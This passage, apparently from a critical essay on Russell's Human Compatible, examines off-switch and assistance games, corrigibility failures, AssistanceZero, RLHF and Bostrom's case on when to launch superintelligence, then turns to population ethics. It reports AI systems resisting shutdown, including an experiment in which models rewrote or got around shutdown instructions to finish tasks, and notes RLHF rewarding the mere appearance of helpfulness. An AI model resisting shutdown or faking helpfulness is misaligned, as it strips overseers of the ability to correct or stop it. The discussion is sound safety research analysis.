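In the third row, deferring gains only 0.4 even if Harriet never errs, so Robbie would also stop asking if the time and annoyance a question caused her outweighed that gain. In the last row, he is sure she wants the hotel, so any chance that she will mistakenly stop him is a reason not to ask.

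Russell asks whether Robbie will eventually stop deferring altogether, and answers "yes and yes" (p. 200). The first yes is harmless if Robbie's initial beliefs give some probability, however small, to Harriet's true preferences. His beliefs will then become more accurate as he becomes more certain. By the time he stops asking, he will do what she would have done, and she will never want to switch him off. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a person would still need the switch even if a robot knew her preferences perfectly, because it might lack some fact about the world that she has and choose a plan she knows to be disastrous.

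If Robbie rules out Harriet's true preferences from the start, he can become certain of something false. Suppose he is sure that she values a paperclip at between 25 and 75 cents, but she actually values it at 12. He offers her four paperclips for a staple, and she refuses. He thinks this is a mistake, since even at 25 cents each the paperclips are worth a dollar and the staple only 75 cents. But refusing would be a bigger mistake if she valued paperclips at 30 cents, so he now considers 25 more likely. If he repeats the offer and she keeps refusing, he eventually becomes certain that the figure is 25. He then stops asking permission and has the wrong objective, just like a machine built on the standard model.

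Russell answers that designers should never rule out a preference someone might have, though he admits that this is hard in practice. Robbie might start with a long list of climate concerns, such as sea level, rainfall and hurricanes. If the colour of the sky isn't on the list, he will turn the sky orange to get slightly better rainfall. Russell suggests that when Harriet's choices make no sense given everything on the list, Robbie should infer that something is missing and try to work out what. Russell knew of no working example of such a machine (p. 202).

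Ryan Carey thinks designers can't rely on this. His *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) describes a machine that must choose between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on what the human prefers. In one case in ten, a programmer has made a sign error, so the machine calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Whatever it learns about the human, the faulty machine ranks the risky action first, and an order to shut down gives it no reason to stop. In half of these faulty cases, or 5 per cent of all cases, the risky action loses 50. These losses average 2.5 across all cases, which is more than anyone can gain from the game.

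This doesn't contradict the earlier theorem, which assumes that the machine reasons correctly from correct starting beliefs. But people most need an off switch when engineers have made a mistake that nobody, including the machine, has noticed. Uncertainty about preferences makes a machine cautious only about the things it is uncertain of. To be safe in Russell's way, it would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter. Carey argues that reasoning over every possible world and set of values would take far more computation than any real machine could do. Its designers would have to take shortcuts, any of which might contain an error, so he concludes that the theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button."

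Engineers can't solve the problem by making machines as uncertain as possible, either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot in their game is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has. A robot more uncertain than that defers more but achieves less, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

More recent work supports Russell on the need for some uncertainty. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) have the human first send the robot a set of choices from which it learns her preferences. In their example, she compares risottos made with different amounts of butter. They prove that a robot with no uncertainty about her preferences never defers if she sometimes errs, or if consulting her carries any penalty, even if she never errs. They also ran 1,000 simulations, each with 30 choices by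 a person who sometimes errs, and compared four ways for the robot to learn from them. The robot sometimes deferred with the three methods that tracked its uncertainty, but never with the fourth, which produced a single best estimate of what the person wanted, as an ordinary neural network does.

Benavoli and colleagues conclude that designers shouldn't use systems that ignore uncertainty, because such systems risk disabling their own off switches. The risk is real, but their model, like the original game, counts every failure to consult the human as disabling the switch. They also assume that the robot starts with the right range of possibilities, an assumption that fails in Carey's example.

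### Building obedience in

Russell would rather have the machine want to defer than forbid it to touch its off switch. The logician Moshe Vardi suggested such a prohibition, replacing the goal "fetch the coffee" with "fetch the coffee while not disabling your off-switch." Russell replies that a robot could obey this and still surround the switch with a moat full of piranhas. People have been trying to write tax law without loopholes for thousands of years, and he expects a sufficiently intelligent machine to find a way around any prohibition if it has a reason to (p. 203).

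Carey's games support part of this. When the machine has to obey a shutdown order whatever it believes, the human can gain 0.9 on average instead of facing a loss, by ordering the safe action and shutting the machine down if it does something else. But if a faulty machine can avoid the situations in which the button works, it does so, and the losses return. Carey also considers giving the machine the same reward for shutting down as it would have expected from carrying on, so that it has no preference either way. Even a tiny advantage can then decide what it does. If it can use the button's parts for something else, for example, it has a reason to get rid of the button. A built-in command fails when the machine can get around it, and Russell's method fails when the machine has the wrong beliefs, so engineers might sensibly want both.

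Later in 2025, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon proposed another way to build in obedience, in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. They start from Thornley's proof that, under standard assumptions about rational choice, a machine discriminating enough to be useful will often have a preference about whether its shutdown button is pressed, and will act on it. They propose that obeying a shutdown instruction should take absolute priority over the machine's other tasks, so that no amount of success at those tasks could make up for disobeying. However, a machine with that priority might spend all its time making sure that it hadn't missed an instruction.

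They also argue that people shouldn't have to choose between options they can't compare. Someone torn between freedom and security may pick one today and the other tomorrow. A machine that assumes she always has a preference would treat this as error, and in the off-switch game a higher error rate is a reason not to defer to her. A machine that allowed for incomparable options wouldn't draw that conclusion.

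The same paper describes an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, in which a language model has several tasks to complete and receives a warning that it will be shut down when it starts the next one. Several leading models of the time, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes rewrote or got around the shutdown instruction and carried on. Most models did this more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which normally takes precedence over what users write. This is closer to Russell's coffee robot than the attack on Hugging Face was, because the models interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. But later models may behave differently, and the experiment can't show whether a model trained through an assistance game would do better.

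### Building houses in Minecraft

For years researchers could solve only small assistance games, with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein, Russell and colleagues tried one with more than 10^400 possible goals. In a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, a person builds a house out of blocks, following a blueprint that the AI assistant can't see. The assistant has to work out what she is building and help.

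A standard reinforcement-learning method failed at this. Early in training, most blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues' program, AssistanceZero, separates prediction from choosing actions. It uses a neural network to predict the finished house and the person's next move, then searches through possible sequences of actions, much as the chess program AlphaZero does. To train it, they needed a realistic simulated human, which they built from 18 recorded sessions with five people, combined with some planning ahead.

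When the simulated human worked alone, it needed about 245 actions and completed 90 per cent of the house. With AssistanceZero, it needed about 179 actions and completed nearly 93 per cent. The assistant built about a quarter of the house. Laidlaw and colleagues also trained an assistant to imitate an expert human helper, similar to how companies train language models to imitate human examples at an early stage. That assistant built only 3 per cent of the house and saved the human about four actions.

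Real people then built the same house several times, alone and with different helpers. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. In one case the assistant had made the walls too high. When the player broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant treated this as a correction and removed the rest.

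This is good evidence that an assistance game can produce a useful assistant in a setting far more complicated than a choice between paperclips and staples. It is much weaker evidence about safety, because the experiment had no off switch, the assistant was no more intelligent than the people it helped, and every goal was a house, so the player never wanted something the assistant had ruled out in advance.

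Even in Minecraft, a small change to the reward could have undermined the approach. In one attempt to improve the standard method, Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded the assistant only for the correct blocks it placed itself. They warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant may have a reason to stop the human from building and place the blocks instead.

### How companies train the leading systems

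In 2025, Laidlaw and colleagues described the dominant way to train general AI assistants. A model learns from a large body of text, then imitates good answers, and finally undergoes RLHF, which trains it on people's judgments of its answers. Late that year, Benavoli and colleagues described much the same method, in which a second model learns to predict those judgments and developers use its predictions to adjust the first. Neither paper reports that any company had trained a leading language model by solving an assistance game, which Laidlaw and colleagues leave for future work. RLHF has therefore likely shaped the leading systems of 2026 much more than assistance games have, although a company could have changed its methods without publishing them.

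RLHF partly follows Russell's third principle, since the machine learns about preferences from what people choose. It largely omits the second, because the system doesn't track its uncertainty about what a particular user wants. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that training a model to produce a single highly rated answer discourages it from asking questions first. The people who rate answers can also be fooled, so training may reward a model for seeming helpful when it isn't. An assistant trained this way may still ask questions and obey orders to stop, but the off-switch theorem is no reason to expect it to.

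Laidlaw and colleagues suggest a way to train a language model as an assistant in Russell's sense. One model would play a person with a task that the assistant can't see, and the two would talk for as long as necessary. Another model would then judge whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would gain by asking questions, but not by falsely convincing the simulated person that it had succeeded. However, a mistake in the judging model's description of the task could still mislead the assistant, much as the wrong sign misleads Carey's machine.

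### One Harriet for all of humanity

Russell says readers can think of Harriet as standing for all of humanity, and Robbie for all machines (p. 190). This makes the mathematics manageable, but it leaves out disagreements among billions of people, because Harriet has one set of preferences and is the only person who can press the switch. If a government wanted to turn a machine off and the company that owned it didn't, the off-switch game wouldn't settle whom the machine should obey.

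The proofs also take as given whose preferences make up U. Suppose a plan is worth 30 to everyone now alive, including whatever they feel about their descendants, but would make people born after 2150 worse off by 50. If U covers only the living, U is 30, and they are right to let the machine go ahead. If U also counts the later people equally, U is −20, and approving the plan is a mistake. The theorem holds in both cases, so it can't be used to argue for or against counting people who aren't born yet.

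Whether U includes future generations affects how far the machine should defer to living people. If U includes them and living people often ignore their interests, the decisions of the living will look like errors. In the off-switch game, enough errors are a reason to stop deferring, so including future generations could give the machine more reason to override the people who hold the switch.

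## What people alive today stand to lose or gain

Russell fears that superintelligent machines could subjugate or eliminate humanity, and the last chapter of *Human Compatible* opens with what people would gain if they avoided this. They could stop working as "agricultural, industrial, and clerical robots," and would see life today much as Thomas Hobbes saw life without government, as solitary, poor and short (p. 246). Russell calls this a golden age, and people would miss out on it if they never built the machines.

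Most of the benefits Russell lists could reach people alive today. Personal tutoring works far better than classroom teaching, but few families can afford it. An AI tutor would cost almost nothing per child. AI could also help researchers gradually eliminate disease (p. 101).

Chapter 3 ends by looking much further ahead, with Bostrom's hope for a "jubilant use of humanity's cosmic endowment" (p. 102), meaning the resources of the reachable universe. Russell leaves out the earlier part of Bostrom's sentence from *Superintelligence* (2014), where Bostrom calls reducing existential risk our principal moral priority, at least from an impersonal point of view. Earlier on the same page, Russell mentions building habitats in space, then remarks that he had promised not to talk about science fiction.

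### A prize of $13,500 trillion

Russell's estimate of what AI is worth starts from a more modest hope. He imagines everyone on Earth living as well as an American at the 88th percentile of income, which was about $100,000 a year in 2016. World output would rise almost tenfold, from $76 trillion a year to $750 trillion. To value the extra $674 trillion a year, he *discounts* it, which means counting a dollar for less the later it arrives. At 5 per cent a year, an income that lasts forever is worth twenty times its annual amount:

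$674 trillion ÷ 0.05 ≈ $13,500 trillion

At a 5 per cent discount rate, a dollar that arrives in 100 years is worth about three quarters of a cent today. The first 50 years account for 91 per cent of the total. Everything after the first century, however long humanity lasts, adds about $100 trillion, which is less than two months of the extra income.

Economists who discount like this don't have to believe that people in the next century matter less. They can discount because money invested today grows into a larger sum later. But a figure calculated this way gives the far future almost no weight, unlike Bostrom's 2003 argument, which gives it nearly all.

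In an endnote, Russell cites a much larger estimate by the mathematician I. J. Good, who valued human-level AI at one "megaKeynes," or a million times the worth of the economist John Maynard Keynes (p. 308). Someone had valued Keynes's contributions at £100 billion in 1963, so a megaKeynes comes to about $2.2 million trillion in 2016 dollars, some 160 times Russell's figure. Good based his estimate mainly on the chance that AI would let the human race survive indefinitely, but he later wondered whether it should have been negative. Russell mentions the estimate as a historical curiosity and doesn't base any argument on it.

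Russell's own estimate depends on when the growth arrives, even within a single lifetime. It falls to $9,400 trillion if the growth takes ten years to arrive and $6,800 trillion if it takes twenty. If all the income starts one year late, it loses nearly 5 per cent of its value, or about $640 trillion. Anyone who used the estimate to set the pace of AI research would want to move very fast. Russell uses it only to explain why companies and governments will keep investing. It would be a poor guide to how much danger to accept, because it counts only income and people lose more than that when they die.

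### An asteroid due in 2069

Some AI researchers think it is too soon to worry. The first report of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat." Andrew Ng, a leading expert on machine learning, compared the worry to fretting about overpopulation on Mars.

Russell replies that the case for concern never depended on the danger being imminent (p. 150). When to start work on a problem depends on when it will arrive and how long a solution takes to prepare. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, he writes, nobody would wait until 2068 to begin, because nobody can predict how long the work will take. People are already spending huge sums on more capable AI, whereas they aren't trying to move to Mars by the billion. He thinks a better comparison is a plan to move the human race to Mars without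 considering what people will breathe there.

The asteroid would arrive in 2069, 50 years after Russell's book. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, cites United Nations figures of roughly 73 for world life expectancy at birth and a little over 30 for the median age. If everyone lived to exactly 73, only people who were under 23 in 2019 would live to see the asteroid arrive. Assuming that half the world is under 30, with equal numbers at each age below that, they make up about 38 per cent of humanity, or close to three billion people. The true number is probably higher, because people who have survived childhood can expect to live past 73.

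Three billion lives are reason enough to deflect an asteroid, so the example doesn't depend on the interests of people not yet born. If the asteroid were due in 2200, nobody alive in 2019 would live to see it. People in the 2170s could deflect it for their own sake if the work took 20 years. But if it took 180 years, the only people who could start in time would die long before the impact, so they would have to be motivated by either concern for their descendants or the future-generations premise. Russell's rule about when to start applies in both cases, but people would have different reasons for following it.

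Like Russell's hypothetical asteroid strike in 2069, human-level AI could arrive within the lifetimes of people alive today. In *If We Succeed*, Russell wrote that the vast majority of AI researchers expected it within this century, and a child born in 2019 will be 81 in 2100.

### Leaving the world to machines

Russell lists four ways people might respond to the prospect of losing control (p. 144). They could give up AI research, deny the danger, design machines that stay under control, or resign themselves and hand over the future. He thinks resignation is the worst. It often comes with the idea that more intelligent machines deserve to inherit the planet, and that people can die out comforted by the success of their "electronic progeny."

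Russell's reply to Hans Moravec, that nothing of value would be left, rests on the claim that value for humans is "defined primarily by conscious human experience." Moravec could answer that his superminds would be conscious. Russell allows for this, since he also mentions "other conscious entities," but their experience counts only if it matters to us. Moravec would therefore have to persuade people to care about minds whose concerns they couldn't understand.

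If the machines took over by killing everyone, the victims' own objections would be enough to count against it. A peaceful handover, in which people live long and happy lives, have no more children and leave the planet to machines that feel nothing, raises the same difficulty as the machine that saves energy by persuading people to have fewer children. Many people alive today would hate this ending, and that is a preference like any other, but Russell couldn't rely on it if everyone were content with the handover. Given his phrase about what "matters to us", the preferences of the living are the most natural basis for his reply, but he doesn't say so.

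### What a year's delay has to achieve

The benefit to people alive today is easily enough to justify reducing the risk of human extinction. Suppose a research programme costs $10 billion and lowers that risk by a hundredth of a percentage point. With eight billion people alive, the programme would save 800,000 lives on average, at $12,500 each. Rich countries often spend far more than that to prevent a death.

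Delaying AI is harder to justify because the same technology that could kill everyone might also cure their diseases. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.75 per cent of the world's population. If safe AI would have saved them, a one-year delay would result in those 62 million deaths.

Let p₀ be the risk of extinction if people launch the machine now, p₁ the risk if they wait a year, and *d* the share of people who die during that year. A launch now leaves an expected 1 − p₀ of today's people alive, while waiting leaves (1 − d)(1 − p₁). Waiting is better if:

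p₀ − p₁ > d × (1 − p₁)

A year's delay therefore has to lower the risk by about 0.75 percentage points when the risk is small. If the risk is 50 per cent, a cut of 0.38 points is enough, because the launch has only an even chance of saving the dying.

This calculation assumes that safe AI prevents every death from the day it launches and that unsafe AI kills everyone at once. Medical progress would be slower than that because new drugs need trials and factories. If AI prevented only a third of deaths at first, the required cut would fall by two thirds. The calculation also treats saving a 90-year-old as equal to saving a 9-year-old, and assumes that people care only about their own survival.

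Even so, if only existing people count, lowering a small risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of about 16 months, far less than the ten million years in the toy calculation based on Bostrom's 2003 argument. That calculation assumed a future of a billion years.

### Bostrom's argument for speed

In a 2026 working paper, Bostrom weighs the risks and benefits of superintelligence from a *person-affecting* perspective, which counts only people who already exist. He sets aside the *impersonal* perspective, which also counts everyone who might exist later. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, summarised the paper as a case for pursuing superintelligence even at a non-zero risk to the species, but the acceptable risk in the paper's simplest model is far higher than "non-zero" suggests.

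People now alive have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and at that age's death rate people would live about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, a launch raises life expectancy at any risk of extinction below 97 per cent, because the chance of survival times 1,400 is then more than 40. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

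Bostrom argues that the usual comparison with Russian roulette, for which he cites remarks Russell made in 2024, is misleading because a player can simply put down the revolver. He instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die in surgery but will certainly die without it.

A patient can also wait for a better surgeon. If safety research lowers the risk steadily, the best time to wait before launching is:

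t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here *r* is the rate at which the risk falls, m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40, or 2.5 per cent), and m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). If the expression inside the brackets is 1 or less, people should launch at once. The table shows some of the results.

| Risk if launched now | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
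|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | no wait | no wait | 7 months |
| 20% | no wait | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | no wait | 9 years | 3.9 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years |

Waiting achieves little if safety research is very slow, and people don't need to wait long if it is very fast. Long waits make sense mostly when the risk is high and falls slowly.

Bostrom then makes the model more realistic by letting the pace of safety research vary. He expects research to speed up once developers have a machine capable enough to be dangerous, because they can test that machine and use it in the research. He thinks progress will slow after a few months or years, once the easier problems are solved. He therefore suggests moving quickly until such a machine exists and then pausing briefly before deploying it widely. In some of his scenarios, it is even better to hurry through the first stage to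 reach the period when research is most productive.

People would disagree about when to launch superintelligence. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should generally want an earlier launch than the young and comfortable. If an effective treatment for ageing arrived without superintelligence, all of them would lose much less by waiting. Bostrom considers what happens if death rates plummet before the launch, but he doesn't estimate how likely that is.

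These results depend heavily on his annual death rate of 2.5 per cent. That rate correctly gives people 40 more years on average, but he applies it from the first year, when the actual rate is about 0.75 per cent, so short delays look more than three times as deadly as they are. If the risk is 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay under his formula is eight months. With a death rate of 0.75 per cent, it is eleven years. Eleven years is too long, because today's population will die faster as it ages, but eight months is too short. His more elaborate models start from the same 2.5 per cent, so the pauses they produce are probably too short as well.

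Another problem is that Bostrom measures a catastrophe by how many people it kills. He notes that people might tolerate an even higher chance of misaligned superintelligence, perhaps up to 100 per cent, because such a machine might not kill everyone. By this measure, it would be a success if a human lived for 1,400 years at a machine's mercy, much like a gorilla in a very good zoo. Bostrom could reduce the value of each year to reflect the loss of freedom that Russell's gorilla problem is about, but his examples only consider lives that get better or stay the same.

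### What people want besides more years

The mathematician Olle Häggström was appalled by Bostrom's paper. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that Bostrom counts people's well-being and mostly ignores their preferences. He suspects that most ordinary people wouldn't accept even a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. He offers no survey, but Bostrom concedes that few people would bet their lives on a coin toss that might double the years they have left. Bostrom allows for this with a curve from health economics, on which each extra year is worth less than the one before. But the curve is gentle, and when applied to the simple choice between launching now and never, without discounting, it lowers the acceptable risk only from 97 per cent to about 93.

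Bostrom says in a footnote that his probability of doom can also be read as the expected fraction of humanity that dies. On that reading, the same arithmetic would also justify killing 96 per cent of people so that the rest could live for 1,400 years, because average life expectancy would rise from 40 to 56 years. Very few people would agree to that, and anyone who refuses cares about something besides average life expectancy.

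Häggström also cares about future generations, and objects that the model gives this concern no weight. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, a reader made a similar point about people who want their children to be happy or don't want the world to end. The reply agreed that people have such preferences. The paper discusses love for living relatives but finds that its effects may roughly cancel out, since old people might want to wait for their grandchildren's sake and young people might want to hurry for their grandparents'. It mentions preferences about possible future generations only in a footnote.

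Those preferences could change the answer a lot. Suppose that people now alive, as a group, care as much about humanity continuing as they do about all their own lives. Extinction would then be twice as bad for them, while the deaths during a year's delay would be as bad as before. The cut in risk needed to justify the delay would fall from about 0.75 percentage points to 0.38. If they cared nine times as much about humanity continuing as about their own lives, it would fall to 0.075. The calculation still gives unborn people no standing, because the extra weight comes entirely from what living people want.

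Häggström also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. This too is a claim on behalf of living people, since only they can vote. A supporter of building it quickly could answer that people who will die during a delay haven't consented to the delay either. That is a fair point about the terminally ill, but it is hard to see why it would justify letting a few companies decide for everyone.

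Bostrom is more cautious about the implications of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* than his critic Häggström suggests. He writes that the analysis doesn't by itself support any policy, and he lists many ways a pause could go wrong, including secret military projects and a temporary ban that becomes permanent. In a preface to the forum version, he adds that finding the best date all things considered would require weighing other important factors. He had planned to include the impersonal analysis, but says it might never get done. Häggström calls these caveats deniability, with some justification, because Bostrom does offer "swift to harbor, slow to berth" as a possible practical conclusion.

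Leaving out future generations can reverse the case for caution, not just weaken it. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, posted earlier on the Effective Altruism Forum, found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and that selfish actors who valued their own survival should accept an even higher risk.

### How long people should wait for Russell's proof

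In *Human Compatible*, Russell doesn't ask anyone to delay AI development. Researchers can work on the kind of machine he proposes while others improve AI's abilities, and if that work doesn't slow the others down, nobody dies because a cure was delayed. His position in 2019 therefore requires only that the risk is worth reducing, and the interests of people alive today are enough to justify that.

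The difficulty comes if someone has a superintelligent machine ready before anyone can prove it is safe. Suppose launching it carries a 10 per cent risk, which the kind of proof Russell wants would reduce to 1 per cent. At a death rate of 0.75 per cent, people now alive should be willing to wait up to about twelve years for the proof, or a little less once we allow for ageing. At Bostrom's rate of 2.5 per cent, they should wait just under four. If the initial risk is only 2 per cent, they should wait at most about 16 months, even at the lower death rate.

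Whether living people have reason to wait depends mainly on how dangerous the machine is and how fast the research goes, and nobody knows either. A reader who thinks the danger is large can support a delay of several years without giving any weight to the unborn. A reader who puts it at about 1 per cent can't support a delay of decades on these assumptions, unless people care strongly about humanity's future or later generations count for their own sake. This test applies to Russell's later calls for limits on AI, but not to the proposal in his book.

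Russell also has a reason to reject Bostrom's use of years of life as the measure. Under Russell's first principle, machines should satisfy human preferences, and a longer life is only one of the things people want. If most people would rather die at 80 in a world that humans govern than take a large gamble on living to 1,400, a machine built on his principles would have to respect that preference.

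Long lives would also give people alive today a personal stake in the distant future. If AI gave people the life expectancy that Bostrom imagines, nearly half of those alive at the launch would still be alive a thousand years later, and they would need the machines to stay under control for all of that time. The task Russell describes in *If We Succeed*, keeping power "forever" over entities more powerful than ourselves, would therefore matter to them as well as to future generations.

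## Whether the machine must count people not yet born

A machine that exists to satisfy human preferences needs a way to determine whose preferences to satisfy. On page 174 of *Human Compatible*, Russell asks how a machine should trade off what different people want. For the time being he adopts "the simple approach of treating everyone equally," but says it needs many caveats to work in practice. Perhaps the most important caveat, he writes, concerns "the possibly vast number of people not yet born" and how a machine should account for their preferences.

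Russell seems to have dropped the caveat by page 241, where he writes that his three principles require machines to carry out "the current preferences of current humans." Someone born in 2150 isn't a current human, so on a literal reading the machine gives her no weight until she exists. On that reading, he settles without argument a question he had called one of the most important.

### Whether each generation can wait its turn

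In context, the later passage looks less like a change of mind. Russell has just pointed out that nobody today would want to live by the preferences of second-century Rome, with its slavery and gladiators, and that future generations may find present attitudes to animals just as repulsive. He doesn't want a machine to make anyone's preferences permanent. When he writes "current," he is contrasting living people with machine designers "who may be long dead," not with people who don't exist yet. On this reading, the machine serves whoever is alive at the time, so it will serve people born in 2150 during their lifetimes.

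An endnote supports this reading (p. 320). People in 2019 might want to tie their machines to 2019 preferences because they expect the people of 2099 to be shallow. Russell compares this to writing a constitution that nobody can amend. He says that if the people of 2099 decide, after reflection, to override the 2019 preferences, they should be able to, because "it is they and their descendants who have to live with the consequences."

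Letting each generation direct its own machines works well when a later generation can reverse what an earlier one did. People in 2150 can tell their machines to play a kind of music that was banned in 2090. But if people in 2090 empty an aquifer that took ten thousand years to fill, people in 2150 will have no water, whatever they tell their machines. Russell would let the people of 2099 overrule those of 2019 because they have to live with the consequences. If that gives them a say over their own machines, it is hard to see why it gives them no claim on an irreversible decision made in 2019, though Russell doesn't draw that conclusion in the book.

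On page 11 of *Human Compatible*, Russell writes that the objectives machines should serve are in "all eight billion of us." His *New York Times* article from the same year, quoted in the blog post *Stuart Russell reports in the New York Times* (2019), adds "and in generations yet unborn." So Russell didn't think that only living people's objectives matter, but the phrase doesn't specify how much weight a machine should give to those of future people.

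The unborn have no behaviour from which a machine could learn their preferences, but Russell's account of preferences covers hypothetical choices as well as actual ones, and we can sensibly ask what a person born in 2150 would choose. He also points out that human preferences have a great deal in common, so a machine doesn't have to study each person from scratch (p. 212). It can be confident that people in 2150 will want to breathe, even if it can't predict what music they will like. A much harder problem is that the machine's actions may determine how many future people there are.

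### Eight living people and three policies

Russell expects machines to face this problem in practice. China's one-child policy of 1979 changed the size of a future population, and a machine with enough foresight could consider similar plans. He thinks that people will probably ask AI systems for help with climate change and that some solutions may limit or even reduce the population (p. 225).

Russell first states the utilitarian rule as requiring a machine to maximise the sum of everyone's utilities (p. 219). On the next page, he describes Harsanyi's proof as showing that moral decisions should maximise the average. The two rules rank policies the same way if the population is fixed, because every total is divided by the same number, but they may lead to different choices of policy if the population can vary.

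Suppose eight people are alive and must choose between three policies. The numbers in the table measure how well each person's life goes, and a life at zero is neither worth living nor worth avoiding.

| Policy | Each of the eight living people | Later people | Total | Average | Living people's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | eight, at 10 each | 160 | 10 | 80 |
| B | 11 | four, at 2 each | 96 | 8 | 88 |
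| C | 9 | sixteen, at 8 each | 200 | 8.3 | 72 |

The *total rule* adds up the welfare of everyone who will ever live under a policy, and it selects C. The *average rule* divides that total by the number of people and selects A. The *living-only rule* excludes the later people and selects B. Even with complete information about all these people, a machine could not choose a policy until somebody gave it a rule.

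In 1874 the philosopher Henry Sidgwick endorsed the total rule, concluding that a population should be whatever size makes its total happiness greatest. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit showed that this rule leads to what he called the *Repugnant Conclusion*. *Population Ethics*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, describes it as the claim that for any world there is a better one in which nobody's life is more than barely worth living. For example, eight people with a welfare of 10 each have a total of 80. If the population doubles and everyone's welfare falls by a tenth, sixteen people at 9 have a total of 144, so the total rule prefers the larger population. After 22 such steps, there are about 33.5 million people at just under 1 each, and the total is about 33 million.

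The average rule avoids this, but has a worse defect. Suppose there are eight people at 10, and we could add either 1,000 people at 5, whose lives are well worth living, or one person in such agony that her life is at −30. Adding the thousand lowers the average to about 5.0, while adding the person in agony lowers it only to about 5.6. Under the average rule, it is therefore better to create the person in agony.

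A policy D, under which the eight live at 12 each and have no children, shows what is wrong with the living-only rule. That rule ranks D first, because 96 is more than 88, and so does the average rule, because 12 is more than 10. Only the total rule still ranks C first. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen observes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that the case for giving importance to extinction risk depends largely on whether, and how far, humanity's continued existence is morally desirable. That is plainly right for a peaceful end like D, but if a machine instead killed the eight at once, all three rules would rank the result last.

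Russell describes the Repugnant Conclusion and endorses none of these rules. He does say that if people conclude that a bigger population is an improvement, and also care a good deal about how the huge populations of later centuries will fare, they will have to "work much harder on finding ways to move beyond the confines of Earth" (p. 225). This is the closest he comes in the book to Bostrom's argument about the astronomical number of future lives, and it depends on two conditions that he neither accepts nor rejects. Someone could easily accept one without the other. For example, the average rule gives later people full weight in the table but still prefers A, because it doesn't treat extra people as an improvement in themselves.

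### Whom a bad policy wrongs

The four people who live at 2 under policy B may be no worse off because of it, though it looks unfair to leave them at 2 so that their elders can live at 11 instead of 10. Who is born depends on which couples meet and when they conceive, and a policy large enough to affect everyone's welfare would probably change both. The eight people born under A would then not include the four born under B, so those four would never have existed if the living had chosen A. Since their lives under B are still worth living, they can't complain that B harmed them. The eight who would have been born under A can't complain either, because under B they never exist.

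This is Parfit's *non-identity problem*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Nonidentity Problem* ranks it among the most challenging problems in population ethics. It makes taking turns harder to defend, because a policy can leave later people badly off without giving any of them a personal grievance. It also makes population questions nearly impossible for a machine to avoid, since even a plan for new roads changes who meets whom, and therefore who is born.

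One way out is to count children who will actually be born, but not hypothetical extra people. *Utilitarianism* (2026), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, attributes this view to the classical utilitarians. The post argues that they wanted public policy to promote the welfare of the existing community and its future children, and would have rejected longtermism's interest in producing as many happy descendants as possible. Counting people this way gives a clear answer when every policy leads to the same number of births. If B led to eight births instead of four, its total would be 88 + 16 = 104, below A's 160, and the machine would choose A whether or not the same eight people were born under both policies.

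In the original case, though, the number of "children who will actually be born" is eight under policy A, four under B and sixteen under C. If the machine adds up their welfare, it follows the total rule, and if it averages their welfare, it faces the problems with averages. The view reflects how most people think about their obligations to posterity, but it would need a further rule for choosing between policies with different numbers of births.

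### Why a better rule is hard to find

Parfit spent more than thirty years looking for a rule without such consequences and didn't find one. Russell suspects that "we are missing some fundamental axioms" for comparing populations of different sizes (p. 225). In support he cites Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019), but its diagnosis is rather different. Eckersley summarises proofs by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius that several principles almost everyone accepts contradict one another.

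The simplest of these proofs uses four principles, and a small example shows how it works:

1. Take eight people with superb lives, at 100 each. Raise them to 101 and add 1,000 people at 1, whose lives are just worth living. Everyone who was there before is better off and the newcomers are glad to be alive, so this hasn't made things worse.
2. Now share the welfare out so that all 1,008 people have 2. The total has risen from 1,808 to 2,016 and nobody is worse off than anyone else. Someone who cares about equality should accept that this is at least as good, or would accept it if the number of newcomers were larger.
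3. Raise everyone from 2 to 3. This is clearly better.
4. But surely some population of superb lives is at least as good as any population of lives barely worth living. Let the eight people at 100 be such a population. Then they are at least as good as the 1,008 people at 3.

The fourth step contradicts the other three, which together imply that the 1,008 people at 3 are better than the original eight. Adding more axioms can't remove this contradiction. Anyone who wants a consistent ranking has to give up one of the principles, and philosophers disagree about which. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build any particular choice into a machine at present.

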